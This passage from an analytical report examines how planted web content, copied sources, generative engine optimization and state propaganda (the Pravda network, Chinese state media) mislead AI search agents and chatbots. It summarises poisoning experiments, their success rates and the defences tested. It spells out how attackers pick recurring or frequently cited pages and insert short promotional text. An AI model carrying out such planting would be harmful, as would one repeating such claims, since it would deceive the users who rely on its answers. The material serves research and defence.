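Unlike the agents in the Synthetic Web, GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, 4.5 times per task compared with 7.1 without it. It found at least one true record in every run, but it completed one of the two routes in only 16 of 100 runs, compared with 45 without the false document. When the team skipped the search and placed all the records in GPT-5.4's context, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. So GPT-5.4 could usually find the right answer when it had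 all the records, and it failed mostly because it stopped searching too early. In at least two runs, though, it had already seen records that refuted the answer it gave.

*DRNOISE* makes the truth unusually hard to find, because an agent must piece it together while a single sentence states the falsehood. When a report that stated the right answer outright replaced one of the two routes to the truth, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Many real questions have a source that states the answer outright, and for those the headline drops in score probably overstate the danger. Even with the report, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could solve when nothing misled it. A general instruction to verify the evidence helped less, raising the score from 12 to 28.

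GPT-5.4 often followed the false document even when it did not look official. On tasks it could otherwise solve, the model followed a false trade review 84% of the time and a false audit report 83% of the time. The rate fell to 54% when the claim was presented as a hedged, anonymous forum post.

Position seems to matter less than the anchoring hypothesis implies. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) planted documents that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was working on. These documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3, with a stronger effect when they appeared later or looked more like an answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the effect of text order varied by model. Order moved Qwen3.5-27B by 44 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B by 39 points in the other, and it barely moved GPT-6 Sol.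 These findings don't rule out anchoring in the models that Shah and Ozgur tested, but a simpler explanation for most of the results is that agents accept whatever looks like a direct answer and then stop, and the first result often looks like one.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) assembled 5,933 pieces of credible-looking but misleading material and found that agents that write long reports could also carry the false conclusions into their final text.

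### Three sources, or one source three times

An agent that treats copied pages as corroboration overstates the evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by 4. Three of them give

$$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

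or 64 to 1 in favour, a probability of 98.5%. Now suppose the second and third pages copied the first. They would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1:

$$1 \times 4 \times 1 \times 1 = 4$$

If the pages are copies of one source, the odds that their claim is true are 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent that counts pages will be 98.5% confident whether the pages are copies or independent. With copies, it expects to be wrong one time in 65 but is wrong one time in 5.

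*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines sources as independent if, once we know whether the reported fact is true, learning what one source reports doesn't help us predict what another will report. Three newspapers that print the same agency story are not independent in this sense, however careful each one is.

Counting copies as separate sources can also reverse a decision. If, for example, three trade directories copy supplier A's old certificate from A's website, the certifier's own register may still list the certificate as lapsed. Assume even starting odds, with the copied certificate favouring validity 4 to 1 and the register favouring the opposite conclusion 20 to 1. The correct odds that the certificate is valid are then 4 to 20, or about 17%. If the agent treats the directories as three separate sources, it gets 64 to 20, or about 76%, and the bakery orders its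 bags from A.

Copying is often partial. For example, two reporters may start from the same press release and then each make a few phone calls. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is right 65% of the time. The first column below gives the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

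| Correlation | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third reports would otherwise add.

Shao and colleagues then gave models the same problem, with the correlation stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without step-by-step reasoning, treated three exact copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. Telling the models to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. The same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded evidence they had been using correctly.

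So the best models can do this calculation if somebody tells them how the reports are related. Search results rarely come with that information. Metales and colleagues tested what happens without it, using 80 false claims about invented people. They showed each claim in one report, in three identical reprints under different outlets' names, or in three reports with different wording. In a further version, a note explained that the three reprints were all one wire story. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

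| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three wordings | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Reprints had a very large effect on the two small models. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, but these figures come from forced true-or-false answers, which can hide a change in confidence because a model will answer "true" whether it is 80% or 98.5% sure. When the models could also answer "unsure", three reprints raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's "true" answers from 11% to 59%, and phi4's from 33% to 96%.

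Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero in the last column isn't quite a success, because with the note the model rejected every claim about the invented people, including the true ones. A claim in three reports known to share a source should be as believable as a claim in one report. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning instead.

Repeating a claim can sway a model even when the repetitions openly come from one source. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and a social media account, and printed the account's claim twice under the same username. All 13 models then preferred the account's version. When two different accounts backed the claim but its text appeared only once, the models sided with the government. They responded more to repeated text than to the number of accounts behind it. Systems that retrieve documents can create such repetition by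 accident, such as by storing the same record several times. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), four copies of one record shifted six models' decisions by 9 to 52 points.

Copies are common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication, rather than attempts to deceive.

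An agent could try to remove the copies before weighing the evidence, but it has to recognise them first. The team's software, which compares wording, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three AI models had rewritten. Rewording also made the copies more convincing to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every lie that came in three wordings.

*Data Fusion* (2015), a work on reconciling conflicting databases, points to shared mistakes as a sign of copying that can survive rewording. Two directories that both give supplier A's correct address may have obtained it independently. If both give the same wrong postcode, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. To use this sign, the agent must be able to tell which shared details are wrong, and in a data void it may have nothing to check them against.

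## Content planted on the open web to steer agents

Anyone can publish a web page, so a seller who wants agents to recommend a product can write some of the pages those agents read. This works only if a search returns the page, the agent uses it, and the planted claim appears in the answer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, although an agent can also use a page without citing it. Governments also plant content for political ends, but sellers have a simpler motive and an industry that offers to help them.

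### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of shaping content so that AI products retrieve it, cite it or name what it promotes. It grew out of search engine optimization, in which site owners try to move their pages up a list of search results. *SafeGEO* (2026) describes GEO as broader in scope, because the site owner also wants the AI to absorb the page's content and recommend the product. People reading an agent's answer may see only that recommendation, without the competing links they would see in a list of search results.

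Much of this is ordinary marketing. Suppose supplier A, the packaging firm from the bakery example, renews its certificate and posts it in plain text so that agents can read it. That helps the bakery as well. A might also publish an article ranking itself as the best supplier of bread bags. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that, by May 2025, practitioners had noticed Google's AI answers citing self-promotional lists like this as authorities. A person who sees that A published the ranking can discount it, but an agent may leave out the publisher when it summarises. Inventing a certificate would be fraud, but A could also deceive by paying people to pose as bakers and praise its bags on forums. Even if everything they wrote about the bags were true, the posts would mislead by looking like independent support.

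Hidden authorship matters because three posts from one seller are no better evidence than one, as with the copied certificates above, but an agent can mistake them for independent sources. A GEO seller quoted in City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* presented this weakness as a selling point, saying that when the AI "cross-verifies information from multiple sources", it puts the client first, and users don't know they are looking at an advertisement.

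Some people publish content aimed at AI systems without promoting any product. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) describes content farms that use generative AI to earn advertising revenue. Monthly ad requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search engine. Google presented the new wording as a clarification of its existing rules, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The rules work better against content farms than forum posts, because Google can demote a site that breaks the ban on mass-producing pages to influence rankings, but it is unlikely to demote all of Reddit over one dishonest comment. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites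 research finding that AI search engines filter out older tricks for gaming rankings, but that text written to influence the model still works.

### The same few pages

A research agent runs many searches, and an outsider can't predict their wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that this variety protects the agent from any single bad page less than one would expect, because different searches often return the same pages.

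The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The topics included cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. The researchers chose subjects where people value advice from other users and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

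User-generated content, meaning pages that ordinary visitors can write or edit, made up 16.7% of the web addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of those pages were on Reddit. The researchers also put the questions to two commercial products, but could see only the pages those products cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748.

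To find out how often the same page came back, the team calculated each page's recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{questions in the topic for which the agent retrieves page } u}{\text{all questions in the topic}}$$

A page that an agent retrieves for 6 of 11 questions has a recurrence of about 0.55. One YouTube video had the maximum recurrence of 1 because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions in a topic comparing two vacuum cleaners. For each of the three agents, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that appeared for two or more questions. Gemini cited 102 such pages, at least one in every topic.

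These figures probably overstate how predictable an agent's reading is. The 176 questions are 16 basic questions with ten rewordings each, and all 11 vacuum-cleaner questions are versions of the same one. A page is more likely to turn up for 11 wordings of one question than for 11 different questions. Still, an attacker trying to reach people who are comparing those two vacuum cleaners would want a page that turns up for many wordings, since real users will also word the question in many ways.

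### Adding one sentence to one page

Zhang and colleagues then tested what happens when someone adds text to a recurring page. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one page's snippet, so they didn't have to post anything on the real web. If the search didn't return that page, the agent saw the original results.

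The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

Exposure means the agent receives the altered text, and a mention means its final report names the invented product. If an agent receives the text in 60% of runs and names the product in 45% of those, it names the product in $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$, or 27%, of all runs. The formula has no term for mentions without exposure because no report named the product unless the agent had received the text.

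| Agent | Received the altered text | Cited the page | Named the product | Named it, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the last column. It is the rate of mentions among runs in which the search returned the altered snippet, as the introduction correctly states. The abstract wrongly describes it as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product.

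The figures count every mention equally, so they don't measure how often the planted text changed the main recommendation. In one published example, Co-STORM added a fictional Austin restaurant to a list that still began with a real one. In another, it called a fictional dating app the top choice.

Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck, which is true of Co-STORM's citations, since it cited the altered page every time it received it. For all three agents, though, the probability of a mention after exposure was lower than the probability of exposure, so exposure was not the larger obstacle to mentions. In a separate test of even shorter additions on one topic, the agents cited the page in most runs where they received it, but named the invented service in fewer than half of those runs.

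Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of reports naming the product to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. The rate also varied by subject. When exposed, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company 67% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency 30%. For STORM, the figures were 100% and 0%. The team suspects that models treat an unknown cryptocurrency more cautiously, which is plausible, but each of these percentages comes from only a handful of runs.

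One extra sentence takes up a large part of a short snippet, so the team also ran a harder test. They gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, and the honest comments around it offered little protection. Exposed agents still named the product 30% to 53% of the time, or in 18% to 31% of all reports.

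Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes a similar experiment with two newer open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and 641 difficult research questions. When the researchers inserted a false document directly into the search results, the agents gave its answer about 80% of the time. When the agents had to find the document themselves among more than 100,000 others, the larger model gave the false answer 22.9% of the time. If it was equally likely to accept the document in both cases, it found the document in only about 29% of runs, and the attack failed mainly because the agent didn't find it. Less specific false documents that didn't fully match the question still succeeded 18.5% of the time. As in *DRNOISE*, the agents searched less after finding the false document, and their stated confidence rose. Salesforce sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in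 the threat, but its results fit those of the academic studies.

Some of the assumptions behind the Cornell figures favour the attacker. The altered snippet always contained the planted sentence, whereas a real search engine chooses which part of a long thread to show. A real comment would also have to survive moderation long enough for the search engine to index it, and the team measured neither. But the team always put the planted text at the end, where an agent that shortens long pages is most likely to cut it off.

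### Supplements

In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were posting covertly so that AI search engines would pick up the posts. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, one moderator later described a thread in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app, waited for replies, and then edited in a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post.

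Zhang and colleagues tested the agent Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and similar compounds. They simulated an attacker who planted text to make the agent recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97, and named the compound in 46 reports (10%).

That is well below Co-STORM's 30.7% in the main experiment, almost entirely because the 460 questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the altered pages. The agent was not much more careful with medical questions. Once exposed, it named the fake compound 46.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the main experiment. That experiment had also included ordinary questions about building muscle and losing weight, for which Co-STORM never received the planted text. The team believes no forum pages recurred for weight loss because health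 authorities and similar sites dominate those results. For the 460 questions, they had selected data voids, compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, where a bad forum post could do the most harm to people asking.

### Three defences and their costs

The team tried blocking user-generated content, screening what the agent reads, and checking what it writes.

The simplest defense was to block eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. This stops the attack on those sites, but the agent didn't run extra searches to compensate. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but the average grade, given by a model on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers argue that such grades mostly reflect how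 well the agent writes and miss the value of first-hand experience. They may be right, since a report on cancelling an internet contract probably benefits from the accounts of people who have tried it. But the experiment doesn't establish how much quality a user would lose. Blocking also doesn't stop attacks through forums missing from the list or through a seller's own website.

A second model can screen each snippet before the agent sees it. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. The team calculated these increases but did not report how many planted snippets the screening would catch.

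They did test a screen that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words, which stand out because their perplexity is high. The planted recommendations were fluent and on average had lower perplexity than real forum posts, so a filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would remove real users' comments and keep the advertising. The best of three such detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

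For the third defence, the team compared each manipulated report with the same agent's report on that question without the planted text. The pairs had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Unmanipulated reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80, so a manipulated report doesn't look unusual for its topic. The comparison is slightly biased against the defence, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. But a developer would have an even harder job in practice, because they would have no clean copy to compare against.

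Moderators can't easily screen out planted content for the agents either. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one, and that a forum can hardly forbid people from recommending restaurants. Triedman said that research agents in effect rely on the judgement of volunteer moderators and editors, who are under growing pressure from the companies trying to get past them. Reddit replied that it has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human.

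### Commercial products on the live web

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial system, because they could not intercept the searches that OpenAI's and Google's products run on their own servers and considered it unethical to post false content on the real web. Gemini often cited user-generated pages, which suggests that the attack could work on it. OpenAI Deep Research cited so few that the attack would probably have few openings, unless the product reads such pages without citing them.

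Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published on the live web, using invented or low-risk topics to limit harm. They tested ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services. They first collected 17,211 citations to see which sites each product cited most. The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the product. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

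In April 2026, the team published articles on nine platforms about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an established topic. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the team could recognise the material in an answer. The percentages below cover only answers given on or after the day an AI product first cited one of the articles.

| Topic | Products that cited an article within a week | Answers citing one | Answers repeating a distinctive detail |
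|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Of the week's 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a detail. DeepSeek did neither for any topic. The AI search products were most vulnerable on the invented concept, which is also the easiest case for a planter because no other page discusses it. An AI search product asked about something with only one source will either cite that source or say it found nothing reliable. On the established topic, the articles had to compete with what others had already written. More than a third of the answers about the invented product cited an article, but fewer than one in twenty repeated anything distinctive from it.

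The team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment. Nine of them got at least one citation or repeated detail, and 28.8% of all 2,100 answers repeated at least one detail. The number of products that picked up a topic ranged from zero to eight.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site showed up in AI answers before a similar article on a rarely cited one. At best, the rarely cited site needed 20 posts to have any effect, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had none within a week. AI search products seem to filter out unknown sites but remain vulnerable to well-known sites that let almost anyone publish. The team deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on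 each of the next four days.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could buy this service. They found 13 companies advertising GEO, with entry prices as high as $2,500 a month. They paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put up 13 posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that had appeared nowhere before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often such services work for a real product.

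### A fitness tracker that didn't exist

The best-known case of commercial manipulation is a demonstration by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. For its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026, CCTV had an industry insider promote the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post, describes how a program called Liqing automatically published expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback for the device. According to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026), the insider gave the tracker impossible technical specifications and generated just over ten articles, and within days two AI models were ranking it highly. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that one popular chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so three days later.

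The case confirms that the method can work on real products with very little content, but it doesn't establish a success rate, because CCTV set out to expose the practice and the published accounts don't say how many chatbots ignored the tracker. The device also had a made-up name, which gave it the same advantage as the invented topics above. But a chatbot recommending fitness trackers has plenty of real ones to choose from, so the planted articles did face some competition.

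Chinese media call this practice "poisoning", which Caixin Global explains as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture consensus. In the terms used here, it is mostly attack by content. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave a similar explanation in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), comparing the practice to giving the AI a reference room that somebody has already arranged.

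Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that regulators and experts in China warned about the practice after the broadcast. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Some sellers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now offered "source management" or help making AI models' understanding of a brand more accurate. Many of the customers were smaller or newer brands that couldn't afford advertising on the big platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics were especially keen, because margins are high and industry standards are still immature. The newspaper also described earlier cases in which fake reviews swayed people buying coffee machines and marketers passed off an invented expert as a doctor at a leading hospital.

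Readers can't easily tell from an AI answer whether someone paid for the pages behind it, because the answer shows a page's address but not who owns the account or who commissioned the post. Liu and colleagues noticed that the accounts their vendor used had previously posted about unrelated businesses. They suggest looking for sudden changes of subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and new pages that AI products cite unusually quickly. They haven't tested how well this would work, and a legitimate marketing agency launching a product for a new client could produce all three signals.

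## State propaganda and the dispute over how much reaches AI answers

The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian state propaganda, publishes about 10,000 articles a day. By comparison, a marketing vendor needed only 13 posts to get an invented research technique into a chatbot's answer. Researchers agree that some of the network's material reaches AI answers, but their 2025 estimates of how often chatbots repeat its false claims ranged from 5% to 33%.

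### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and sells AI developers data on false claims. It found that the Pravda sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. This material includes 207 claims that NewsGuard judged provably false.

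These sites have few readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably writing for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with a narrative so that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and agents, are more likely to reproduce it.

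This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A cheap automated operation that publishes things few people want to read would also have low readership. Viginum found that the network tries to raise its pages in search results, which would help it reach people as well as AI. The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different set of fake news sites, so his remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea but doesn't establish what Pravda's owners want.

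### Two routes into an answer

A propaganda article can reach an AI answer through live search or through training data. Developers can block a site from search in minutes, but they can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

There is direct evidence that propaganda reaches answers through live search, because chatbots cite the pages they use. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, 56 of 450 answers linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims. One chatbot reported that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. The article appeared only weeks before the audit, so the model could not plausibly have learned the story in training.

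It is much harder to show that Pravda has influenced a model through training. Two of the ten chatbots in the audit repeated false claims without citing sources, but they could have searched without showing it, or repeated a claim because the question assumed it was true. Some developers take the risk seriously anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda's domains from the model's training data and filtering Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the other side of some subjects. These precautions aren't evidence that the grooming worked on anyone else's model.

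Better evidence on training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large public training set with Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from an official app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in the training set, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this state material. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copies.

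The team then tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2 13B, a small model with little Chinese in its original data, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets also moved the answers in that direction, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

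Outside researchers can't run that experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. Commercial models completed 3% to 10% of 20-word phrases typical of state media when given the first ten words. Nine research assistants also compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the split was about even. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. When the team repeated some of these tests on newer models, the main patterns held.

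These results are strong evidence that state media can influence a model through its training data, but they don't show that Pravda has done so. Chinese state media are far larger and older than Pravda, and Waight and colleagues think their influence on models has so far been unintentional. The studies also measured how favourable an answer was, and an answer can favour a government without repeating a specific falsehood. Separate experiments have tested how little poisoned data it takes to change a model, which is relevant to whether a smaller network could influence one deliberately.

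### The audits

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested that finding the following month in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). Their 13 prompts covered five of NewsGuard's claims, three claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five narrow claims that closely matched stories on Pravda sites. They entered each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim.

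In the newest of the large tests, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines on 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a separate audit of pro-China claims that NewsGuard ran at about the same time. In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, counted how often chatbots cited Russian state sources when asked about the war in Ukraine, whether or not the answers were true.

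| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims; neutral, leading and malign | 450 from 10 chatbots | 34% repeated the claim, 18% gave no judgement, 48% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly on narrow claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in 5 languages; neutral, biased and malicious | 300 from 4 chatbots | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
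| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 narratives; neutral and leading | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked the claim; 7% didn't challenge it at all |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 10 pro-China claims; neutral and leading | 440 from 11 chatbots | 24% repeated the claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |

### Why the rates differ

The wording of a question strongly affects how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. In the ISD test, they did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, such as a request for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's March audit were malign, while the NPR test had none. NewsGuard defends these prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by pointing out that real propagandists use chatbots this way. But a malign prompt mainly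 tests whether a chatbot will help someone write propaganda, so an overall rate that includes such prompts is a poor guide to how often an ordinary reader is misled.

A small change in wording can undermine a replication. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he had not banned it, and six repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers cited Pravda, according to their study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

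Timing could also explain that difference. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and argues that later tests find fewer errors because fact-checks have appeared in the meantime. In an informal test of the Truth Social and effigy claims, published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checks. A low error rate in a later test therefore doesn't prove that the original rate was wrong, but it does suggest that a chatbot's mistake about a particular claim may not last long.

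Chatbots make more errors on obscure topics than on familiar ones. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda in the Misinformation Review study, 14 responded to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the team's own narrower ones, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated 35% of pro-China claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. They suggest the reason is that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, so the gap may partly reflect wider news coverage of those claims.

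### One set of answers, three headlines

Auditors can also get very different rates from the same answers. Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers about a false claim that a Danish minister bought a vineyard with aid money.

| What the answer did | Answers | Cited a propaganda site |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 80 | 24 |
| Repeated it, but added a doubt | 14 | 8 |
| Repeated it with no challenge | 6 | 3 |
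| Total | 100 | 35 |

Chatbots cited propaganda in 35% of answers, repeated the false claim in 20% and left it unchallenged in 6%. A headline could accurately use any of these figures, but 24 of the 35 answers that cited propaganda told the reader that the claim was false.

ISD's rate is of the first kind, and so is the one in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank. Siskind asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, and found that 57% of answers cited "state-aligned" media. This category included Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, which 52% of answers cited. The rate would be far lower if Al Jazeera were classed as a news organisation instead. For neutral questions about Ukraine, 20% of answers cited Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency. Siskind acknowledges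 that the answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite, but points out that a careful user who clicks on the links will read the propaganda.

NewsGuard's rate is of the second kind, because NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation even if the answer adds a warning. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. About ten other answers cited Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily mislead a reader. Including them would raise the study's rate from 5% to about 7%, so the difference in classification probably explains only part of the gap between the two rates. The choice of chatbots, the prompts and the delay must explain much of the rest.

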